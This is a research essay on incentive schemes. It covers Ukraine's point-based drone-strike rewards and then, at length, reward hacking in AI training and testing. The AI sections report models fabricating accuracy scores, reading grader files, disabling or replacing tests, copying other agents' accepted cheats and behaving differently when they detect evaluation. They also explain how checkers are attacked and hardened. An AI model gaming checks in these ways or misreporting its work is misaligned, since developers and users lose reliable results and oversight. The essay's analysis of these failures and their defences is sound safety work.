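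Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, the agency behind the shop, said the change was a response to the Russians pulling their vehicles out of reach and sending small groups of infantry forward instead. The tenfold reward for a prisoner exists because Ukraine can exchange captured soldiers for its own. It also gives drone crews a reason to accept a surrender, which a reward for kills alone would not.

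*Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026) credits the higher reward for hitting soldiers with "measurable improvements". Comparing December 2025 with the full year gives a rough test. Army Technology (2026) gives 819,737 strikes for 2025, and Fedorov said that about 240,000 of them had killed or seriously wounded a soldier. For December alone, *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) gives 106,859 targets, including 35,000 soldiers.

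| | All targets hit per month | Soldiers killed or seriously wounded per month | Soldiers as a share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 (average) | 64,800 | 18,600 | 29% |
| December 2025 | 106,859 | 35,000 | 33% |
| March 2026 | 151,200 | 35,300 | 23% |

The number of soldiers hit almost doubled between the first row and the second. If soldiers had remained 29% of all targets, about 30,700 would have been hit in December, so a shift towards soldiers accounts for only about a quarter of the increase. The rest came with a rise in strikes of every kind. The higher reward may also have encouraged some of that rise, but units had more drones, the Russians were attacking on foot, and bare winter trees gave them less cover. The comparison is even rougher because the average includes several weeks after the reward increased.

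The ministry has kept expanding the list of rewarded work. Units began to earn points for evacuations by ground robot in December 2025, and in 2026 for the work of snipers, army aviation and the mobile crews that shoot down Shahed attack drones. The ministry also planned to adjust points for distance, to encourage strikes on supply routes. Adding neglected work to the score is one remedy for the problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, but officials in Kyiv then have to decide how many points each kind of work should earn.

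### What the totals count

In January 2026, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, presented the 2025 results and said that drones now destroy more than 80% of enemy targets (President of Ukraine, 2026). The 820,000 targets recorded as hit included 240,000 soldiers, 62,000 items of light equipment, 29,000 of heavy equipment and 32,000 drones. These add up to 363,000, or 44% of the total. The list does not cover the other 457,000, which may include targets such as dugouts, for which the scheme also awards points.

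A hit is not necessarily a loss for the enemy. The figure for soldiers combines the dead with the seriously wounded. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, points out that some of the wounded may return to the front. News reports have blurred these distinctions. Euromaidan Press called the 240,000 soldiers "confirmed kills", and Army Technology wrote that the strikes had "eliminated" their targets.

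The total has since grown sharply. On 19 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced more than two million hits for the year so far, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026). Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. But the number of soldiers killed or seriously wounded did not rise with them, and in August it was 30,246, lower than in March. Soldiers made up about 16% of the targets in 2026, compared with 29% in 2025. Hits on drones account for much of the difference, with about 59,000 in August alone, nearly twice the figure for all of 2025. Because the mix of targets changed, the growth in total hits does not mean that Russia's losses more than doubled.

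Zelenskyy has set a target that recalls the "crossover point" in Vietnam. He said in January 2026 that the best level of Russian losses would be about 50,000 a month, more than the reinforcements Russia can send. Fedorov said that spring that losses had exceeded recruitment for five months in a row. Franz-Stefan Gady, a military analyst in Vienna, thought this estimate reasonable but did not expect Russia to run out of men. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, said the losses were preventing Russia from building up reserves, but that killing infantry would not be enough to win the war.

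### Duplicate claims, wrecks and rivals

The best-documented failure dates from the scheme's first months. In December 2024 one brigade reported more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most successful drone units. Neighbouring units, which knew what had happened in that sector, did not believe it. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated and reports in *Destruction rating* that the brigade had fought well, but its database listed one soldier's death several times. He also found that it listed two four-man assault groups as killed, although the video did not show this, and listed as destroyed an armoured vehicle that had not been hit.

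These errors were visible in the videos, but Butusov writes that nobody in Kyiv had noticed them because the president's office had just taken over drone distribution from Fedorov and it was unclear whom the reviewers answered to. The brigade lost 300 points after a reassessment. Butusov attributes the errors to the brigade's different way of verifying its results and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

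The reviewers then tightened their procedures, and units gained access to their neighbours' strike reports. As in a prize court, rivals now help check each claim. They know the ground, and they have a reason to catch false reports, which can win drones that would otherwise go to them. Butusov saw a drawback, because units that can see one another's results compete for the same targets.

A soldier who gave his name as Dymytro complained to the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. The video of such a strike is genuine, but whether the strike is useful depends on the vehicle's condition. Burning a damaged tank before the Russians can tow it away may be worth a drone, while hitting a burnt-out one is a waste. A reviewer needs earlier footage of the same vehicle to tell these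 cases apart, and DELTA may contain that footage if another unit filmed the vehicle.

This is one man's account, and the BBC reports neither an official reply nor an estimate of how often it happens. The BBC contacted soldiers in more than a dozen units and got mixed answers. A soldier in the 22nd Mechanised Brigade called the scheme "a decent motivation" for worn-out men. Another said points would not stop people from deserting.

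Rankings also reward units for being where the enemy is. In *Best UAV units*, a broadcast from February 2025, Butusov noted that a single drone platoon had come 14th among the units that hold a section of the front. It was defending the village of Terny against two Russian divisions, so it had many targets. He said that holding a line is important but may not earn points, and proposed a separate ranking for units that roam the front looking for targets. A commander who reads the combined ranking as a measure of skill could repeat the RAF's mistake with the Big Wing, even if every video is genuine.

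### How far to trust the reviewers

Butusov said in the same broadcast that 99% of the data were accurate. He cited no audit, and the rating had been partly his own idea. If he was right and the rate was the same in 2025, about 8,200 of the 820,000 hits recorded that year would still have been wrong. False claims would also do more harm if concentrated in a few units than if spread evenly.

The reviewers' workload has grown since then. In October 2026 they accepted about 8,300 hits a day. At two videos per hit, that is about 16,600 clips a day, plus those for the claims they refused. If each accepted hit took five minutes to judge, the work would require about 86 people working eight hours a day. The ministry publishes monthly totals of accepted hits, but not the rejection rate or the result of a second review, either of which would help to show whether reviewers have maintained the standard.

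Most of the evidence about ePoints comes from people who run the scheme or benefit from it. About 95% of Ukraine's drone units had joined by spring 2026, so few units remain outside it for comparison. The Washington Post could not independently verify the videos that one brigade showed it. Russia controls the best evidence of its own losses and has a strong incentive to misrepresent it.

Russian channels have also spread false accusations. One video, styled as investigative journalism, alleged that Ukrainian soldiers were uploading old or AI-generated footage and selling the drones they received. *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation alleging “corruption”*, a reply from the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, traced the story to a Telegram channel impersonating a Ukrainian brigade and found no trace of the website that supposedly sold the fake clips. These findings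 are good reason to dismiss the video, but they don't show how many false claims the reviewers catch. The agency says only that DELTA has ways of checking footage.

Ukraine's state auditor has examined the grants that the reviewers' employer, the fund, makes to weapons developers, but not the fund's work on strikes. The Accounting Chamber of Ukraine's *Розвиток інновацій та технологій для потреб оборони під час воєнного стану* (2025) found that weak internal controls had left the fund and its ministry without proper measures of their effectiveness. Some of the programme's official quality indicators recorded how much money it had received and what share of projects it had financed, rather than what the projects had achieved.

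## Tests of leading AI models: how often they game their checks

Experiments such as Helff and colleagues' train puzzles can show that a flawed checker makes a model cheat, but they can't show how leading models behave, because developers train those on many kinds of tasks with several kinds of reward. So researchers give the finished models tasks with loopholes and record what the models do.

Such tests seldom show what caused the behaviour. For example, Helff and colleagues found GPT-5 listing trains instead of stating a rule, but only OpenAI could retrain GPT-5 with a stricter checker to see whether the listing stopped. A more capable model may also find more loopholes, regardless of the rewards used to train it.

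### Shortcuts in realistic tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on work such as searching server logs, reconstructing missing records and speeding up a program. Each model worked on an isolated computer, and its instructions did not mention cheating. A grader outside that computer calculated the correct result independently. A separate program searched the log of the model's actions for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's files or inventing the result of a skipped step, so a run with a correct answer could still count as an exploit.

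In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, made up plausible scores and submitted them with an empty file in place of the program. This was the same kind of false report as Schwarzkopf's body count of 250.

Thaman gave the models a standard and a hard version of each task. Both had the same loopholes, but an honest solution typically took 23 actions in the hard version and 12 in the standard one. These are the results for seven of the models:

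| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Gupta and Joshi report rates from 0% to 22.3%, a range that combines the lowest rate on standard tasks with the highest rate on hard ones. All 13 models had higher rates on the hard tasks, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually. This fits the earlier audit arithmetic, in which cheating has a greater advantage over honest work as honest success becomes rarer.

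Thaman also linked tasks into chains, with each task using the result of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and much more common in chains of five. The fifth task was the first one graded on data the model could not see, and Thaman thinks models took more shortcuts once they could no longer check their own work. A longer chain also offers more chances to cheat, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

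### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

The best evidence comes from two DeepSeek models with the same design and initial text training. DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly on worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers. R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of standard runs, compared with 0.6% for V3, and the gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

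Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, or V3 may have learned to avoid them from its training examples. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because the two models differ in all their later training.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning, also cheated more than GPT-4o, but they are more capable too. Capability alone does not explain the differences, because Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks and had no detected exploits on the standard ones.

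### Closing the loopholes

Thaman then hardened the test environments by hiding the grader's files, varying intermediate results, verifying each step and rejecting badly formed output. The average exploit rate across all models and tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the models did not need the loopholes to complete the tasks.

Stronger protection for the grading process cut exploits by 41.5% on its own, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%. Both precautions take little effort. The original environments followed common practice in public tests of AI agents, some of which leave the test files where the agent can read them. Thaman had not weakened the environments to make the improvement look large.

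The remaining 0.8% includes only exploits that the log-searching program could recognise. Thaman checked 50 runs that the program had passed and found no missed exploits. But a sample of 50 could contain none even if the program missed exploits in 5% of the runs it passed, so the true rate after hardening could be several times higher. Thaman also expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

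### Planting loopholes that can be monitored

Cheating is hard to find in the records of ordinary tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for it in OpenAI's o3. On one set of tasks, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. Where they found cheating, they read every other run of the same task and found many more attempts, most of which they had missed at first because the attempts had failed. On another set, a second AI model flagged suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms.

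In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. They gave models text-based games, each with a folder containing the solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions. The software automatically recorded when a model opened a forbidden file or used the bug.

The test covered 12 models and 21 games, with three games in each session. The share of sessions with at least one hack, averaged over four kinds of loophole, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models differed in which loopholes they exploited. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of sessions, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60%. These percentages are imprecise because each model had only 25 sessions with a planted bug.

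Models generally hacked more in harder games, in line with Thaman's results. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them without eliminating them. In a word game where models remembered earlier rounds, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

This method makes counting reliable, but the count depends on how the designer defines a hack. A model that opened the solution file counted as hacking even if it did not use the answer. The monitor also misses any loophole the designer did not know about.

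### Rates in newer models

The newest model in Thaman's comparison is Claude Opus 4.5, so the comparison's rates do not describe the leading models of late 2026. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication, but they had little reason to want this finding in it.

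The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

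Models seem especially likely to game their checks on long tasks. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a secondhand summary, states that METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. A buyer who counted only successes would have credited the models with the runs that involved cheating.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, included tests with tasks that no honest solution could pass. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes on the card, gives the following cheating rates:

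| Model | Coding, no added instruction | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use, neutral instruction | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every column. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when told not to cheat than without that instruction. These percentages are far above Thaman's partly because cheating was the only way to pass, so they do not show how often the models cheat on ordinary work.

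Similarly, in more recent news, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report on 6 December that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Cheating rates can evidently fall as well as rise from one model generation to the next.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might also learn to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught models ways to make failing code appear to pass, either by describing the tricks in the instructions or by training the models on invented documents about them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on coding tasks where the tricks worked, taken from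 Anthropic's own training programme, and tested the models in unrelated situations.

According to Thaman, the models that learned to cheat also showed broader misconduct in some tests, including sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims. The invented documents alone did not increase misconduct, which suggests that the rewarded cheating did.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models for the UK AI Security Institute. All four learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks but told them not to use them. Only the two Olmo models learned to cheat from the documents alone.

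The spread to other misconduct was uneven. In one run, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of the tests designed to tempt it to do so, but misbehaved in only 2.5–5.5% of tests of three other kinds. In a second run of the same training, the rate of framing was 39%. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than a copy trained in the same way with the loopholes closed, which is good evidence that cheating contributed. But the documents alone had already increased misconduct in two of the four models, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment.

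Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised three simple tricks without learning a general habit of cheating. Their models may also have been too small or lacked the training that gives Claude a stable character.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that certain changes to training reduced the spread of misconduct. One is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions permit or even request cheating. The reasoning is that misconduct spreads when a model learns from its bad behaviour that it is a bad model. If the instructions allow cheating, the model can learn to cheat without learning that it breaks rules.

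The benefit was unclear in the British replication. The model learned to cheat under all six versions of the instructions, and inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of two kinds of misconduct. Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain the difference. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) adds that common remedies can hide misconduct until a trigger appears in the context, so a test without the trigger would overstate their success.

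### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also start cheating without further training, because it sees another agent cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming task with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and allowed agents to stop and report the problem.

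Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents cheated more often when promised acceptance, even without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and were not told this. Agents may have taken the statement as permission. Team records that contained cheats also showed agents a working method, which helps to explain why many copied cheats marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too.

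Correcting a verdict afterwards had a limited effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better when the cheat had not yet been marked as accepted. After such a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted.

Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

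Vaid also planted one persistent cheat in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites a different experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a rival OpenAI model.

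These agents cheated more when they saw others succeed, much as Soviet managers copied one another's frauds. The managers conspired for bonuses and protection, but the agents needed no agreement and gained nothing from a teammate's success.

Cheating has also spread without a researcher planting the first case. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a gap in the proof checker that let fraudulent proofs through, and the system automatically added them to a shared library. Other agents found them there while looking for useful techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

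### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, they linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

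Golechha and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did. The samples were small, but if the effect is real, tests can make a model look safer than it is.

Planted loopholes may be especially easy for models to recognise, since the answer is seldom in a nearby file in real work. Thaman's environments should look less like traps because their weaknesses came from common testing practice. However, Thaman did not measure whether the models suspected a test, so some of the lowest exploit rates may be partly due to models being cautious because they thought they were being tested.

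## Comparing designs: which checks carry over to AI training

Armies and factories checked results in many ways, and AI developers have tried versions of most of them. People and trained models respond to rewards differently, so how well a check worked with soldiers may not predict how well it works with a model.

### How a policy differs from a person

A policy gets far more attempts than a person. Suppose one wrong answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the checker always accepts. An officer who makes up 100 reports has about a 10% chance of finding the trick, while a policy that produces 5,000 wrong answers will almost certainly find it.

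A policy also has no career and cannot go to prison, so the threat of an audit does not deter it as it might a person. An automatic checker has no career either and, unlike the Luftwaffe's head of intelligence, no superior who wants good news. However, the developers who choose the checker may want their model's scores to rise.

Developers can recheck a model's work cheaply by storing every answer, rerunning the code on an identical computer and applying a new test to old results. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) rechecked 873 programs from an existing training set for about $46 in model fees.

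Soldiers and managers also had goals and scruples beyond the reward. Trained models have something comparable, since some cheat much less than others given the same loophole. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. But Llama may have cheated less because it was worse at finding the loophole.

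Reward can also override a model's instructions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instructed a model to give wrong answers to maths problems, then rewarded it when an AI judge accepted its answer. The model learned to ignore the instruction and became about as accurate as a model that was not given it. In the same experiments, a model told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them, because it earned more when the judge rejected them. An instruction is probably easier to override than a tendency built up over long training, and Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Still, a developer should not rely on a model's values if training keeps rewarding it for acting against them.

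Eight designs from the historical cases have counterparts in AI training:

| Design | Historical case | AI counterpart | Verdict for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Body counts in Vietnam | Rewards based on the model's own answers | Fails in long runs without outside checks |
| Token of proof | Scalps | A file, name or phrase that the checker looks for | Fails if the token is easier to produce than the result |
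| Second measure | Weapons counted beside bodies | Extra or hidden tests | Works if one trick cannot satisfy both |
| Independent assessor | Colombian courts | A separate AI judge | Helps, but needs repeated retraining |
| Refusal at delivery | Soviet weapons inspectors | Testing finished work on an isolated computer | Works where the work itself can be tested |
| Random audit | Photographs of night bombing | Checking a sample against trusted answers | Works if audits are reliable and frequent |
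| Hearing between rivals | Prize courts | Debate between models | Promising, with evidence only from maths |
| Punishment afterwards | Soviet fraud trials | Penalties in training, or removing cheating from later training data | Does not deter, but can correct |

### Self-reporting

American officers in Vietnam supplied the body counts on which their promotions depended, and many inflated them. A model does something similar when its own answers determine its reward. In one common method, the model answers a question many times, and training rewards each answer that matches the most frequent one.

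Rewarding a model for matching its own most common answer can work at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers were scattered, so when the most common answer was wrong, few others matched it, and most wrong answers were still correctly denied a reward. On a small set of competition problems, the method raised one model's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

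In a study of longer runs on full-sized training sets, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. The policy could raise its reward without false reporting, by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong.

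A modest amount of outside checking made a large difference. One team used the proof checker Lean to test the most common answer before rewarding it, and its models did almost as well as models trained on the true answers. Another team obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the team chose the problems carefully, but not when it chose them at random. Self-reporting is therefore defensible for short runs, or as an easy first step before a real check.

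### A token of proof

A scalp showed that someone had died but not who. AI agents can supply similarly weak evidence. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, running a dummy process with the right label, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions with a script that printed them.

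AI judges can also accept a sign of the result in place of the result itself. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which the judge tended to accept answers that opened like reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

Sometimes no better evidence is available. One task required an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover it. Zhong and colleagues point out that the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test computer. The checker would need access to the underlying disk to tell the difference.

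Developers can search a checker for such weaknesses before training begins. Ray (2026) did this in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, commands to other software and short Python programs, along with a stricter version of each. Ray then ran both versions on the same generated answers, and any answer that only the faulty version accepted pointed to a possible exploit.

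| Type of answer | Wrong answers accepted by the faulty checker | Most effective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | Require a clearly marked final answer |
| Software commands | 86.9% | Check the values in the command as well as its form |
| Python programs | 55.7% | Ignore printed text and add hidden tests |

The strict checkers accepted none of these wrong answers, but the faulty ones were easy to exploit. A simple search that tried answers from a fixed pool and observed only the reward beat the faulty arithmetic checker within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all 100.

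Ray put the bugs in on purpose, so these percentages don't show how common such bugs are. A test of existing software is more informative. Math-Verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none, but it could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. A third program rejected all 80 wrong commands because it could not read any of them, so counting only wrong acceptances would have given it a perfect score.

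A fault search needs little computing power, since Ray ran everything on an ordinary computer, but it finds only the kinds of fault its author thinks to generate. A token is safe to reward only if producing it takes as much work as producing the result.

### A second measure

In Vietnam, the low number of captured weapons cast doubt on the body count of Operation Speedy Express. Colombian soldiers got around the same check by leaving weapons beside their victims. A second measure helps only if the trick that satisfies the first measure fails on it. The checker that renamed the trains in Helff and colleagues' puzzles met this condition.

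*Arctic-SWE* (2026) provides direct evidence from training. It strengthened the tests for thousands of programming tasks so that they rejected known shortcuts but still accepted the known correct solution. It then trained models on 4,889 tasks with either the original or the strengthened tests, leaving the tasks otherwise unchanged. The model trained with the strengthened tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the model trained with the original tests had not scored above 55.5 by step 350.

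Weak tests do not always harm training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with short Python exercises in which weak tests raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed performance on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the policy never learned to trigger the errors. Larger software projects may offer more shortcuts to learn.

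An extra measure can also create a new loophole. In KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics processors, a submission must give correct results and run faster than a reference program. The checker calculates the speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. In Zhong and colleagues' study, an AI attacker made the reference program do useless work, without changing its own program, and achieved a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

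### An independent assessor

Colombian soldiers murdered more civilians where the courts were weak, although stronger courts might have prevented only about a tenth of the deaths. In AI training, the usual counterpart to a court is a second model that judges the policy's answers and is not rewarded for accepting them.

This removes the motive for a dishonest verdict, but the judge still makes errors that can be exploited. One judge's errors are also hard to offset by adding more judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. In another study, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

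Researchers have tried retraining a judge on inputs that it wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers. In five of ten training runs on one set of problems, the policy collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. The researchers searched for short strings of text that produced a yes verdict, retrained the judge to reject them and repeated the training.

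The average number of wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the average improvement. Retraining also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two sets of problems.

But a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The training experiment also covered only one pairing of policy and judge. A different method reduced wrong acceptances of known tricks to 0.1%, but nobody has tested it during training.

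An AI judge is therefore a reasonable choice where no answer key exists, as long as developers keep looking for new ways the policy fools it as the policy changes. The judge is safer when it can consult evidence that the policy did not write.

### Refusal at delivery

Soviet military inspectors tested weapons themselves and refused faulty ones, but factories could wear the inspectors down by resubmitting the same goods. Resubmission doesn't wear down an automatic checker, but a policy can resubmit many more times than a gun factory could, so the checker must have very few exploitable errors.

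Zhong and colleagues first measured how common such errors are. They told three leading models to try to pass 1,968 computer tasks without doing the work, and found that 323 tasks (16%) could be passed this way. A later paper by several of the same researchers reports the same number of successful attacks (3,632) but counts 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860 (22%), so the share is uncertain.

They then automated the repairs in a loop with three roles. One model attacks the checker, another changes the checker to block the attack, and a third solves the task honestly to check that the new checker still accepts a real solution. The loop repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. The researchers let the attacker read the checker's code to compensate for using a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash.

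On KernelBench, the success rate of attacks based on published tricks fell from 62% to 0%, and the success rate of attacks that the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself fell from 76% to 0%. The researchers collected the attacks once and submitted the same ones to every version of the checker, so the results show that the repairs blocked old attacks, but not whether the same models could have found new ones.

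The repairs also made the KernelBench checker too strict. To save effort, the researchers had replaced the honest solver with one fixed solution, which did not use the standard method of submitting code. The final checker rejected every honest submission that used the standard method. After the repair model relaxed two of the rules, the checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and still blocked all the attacks.

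On a more varied set of 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents use a computer's command line, the success rate of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the rate for attacks based on published tricks fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%, which is a serious loss if the rejected solutions were good.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by moving the checker to a separate computer. That computer receives only the files that make up the finished work, so an agent can no longer edit the checker or the software it depends on. A repair also has to pass three tests: a reviewer must confirm that the task has not changed, all known honest solutions must still pass, and a model without hints must be able to solve the task.

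These are the results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks when Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one making the repairs, attempted them:

| Version of the checker | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, no hints | Successful attacks, published tricks | Successful attacks, checker's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| On a separate computer | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
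| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published tricks, but the repairs mattered more against an attacker who could read the code. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in astronomy software. The attacker first replaced the tests with its own. After each repair, it found another weakness. It disabled the function that compared results, then made up answers for the test cases, and finally ended the program before the tests could finish. Without the tests for honest solutions, the final checker would have accepted only 71.2% of honest attempts.

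A checker is not secure if attackers who can see its code beat it 63.1% of the time. Developers should therefore hide the code, although a policy in training can still learn about a hidden checker from its rewards. The attackers were also told to cheat, so these percentages do not measure how often a model would cheat unprompted. Zeng and colleagues have not yet used the repaired checkers in training.

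### Random audits

None of the historical schemes relied on truly random audits. The RAF came close in 1941, when it checked bomber crews' reports against photographs from a hundred raids. It found that most crews who claimed to have attacked their target had not got within five miles of it. In AI training, a developer can check a sample of accepted answers against a more reliable source.

How often a reliable check must be used is disputed. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic problems in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. They then used a fully reliable checker on some of the training steps. Using it on every tenth step helped with milder flaws, but preventing collapse required it on every second step, and even then the policy kept writing "python".

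Moya and colleagues did much better by auditing a quarter of accepted answers, perhaps because their correction directly counteracted each error they found. In the arithmetic experiment, the reliable checker only withheld the reward for the trick. The tasks also differed too much for a direct comparison.

Unpredictable checks also helped in the arithmetic experiment, where a trick that the checker accepted only half the time did not spread, because honest answers earned more. This result fits the earlier audit calculation, which also implies that random audits are least effective on hard tasks.

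Random audits work better in AI training than they did in armies, because developers can rerun the work and feed the findings straight into training, but only where developers have a more reliable check than the one they are auditing. The auditor must know the true outcome, which can be difficult even for code. Of the 873 programs that Rajan rechecked, 169 behaved differently from the correct program in a situation that the task described. For about a fifth of these, two AI reviewers disagreed on whether the difference was a real error.

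### A hearing between rivals

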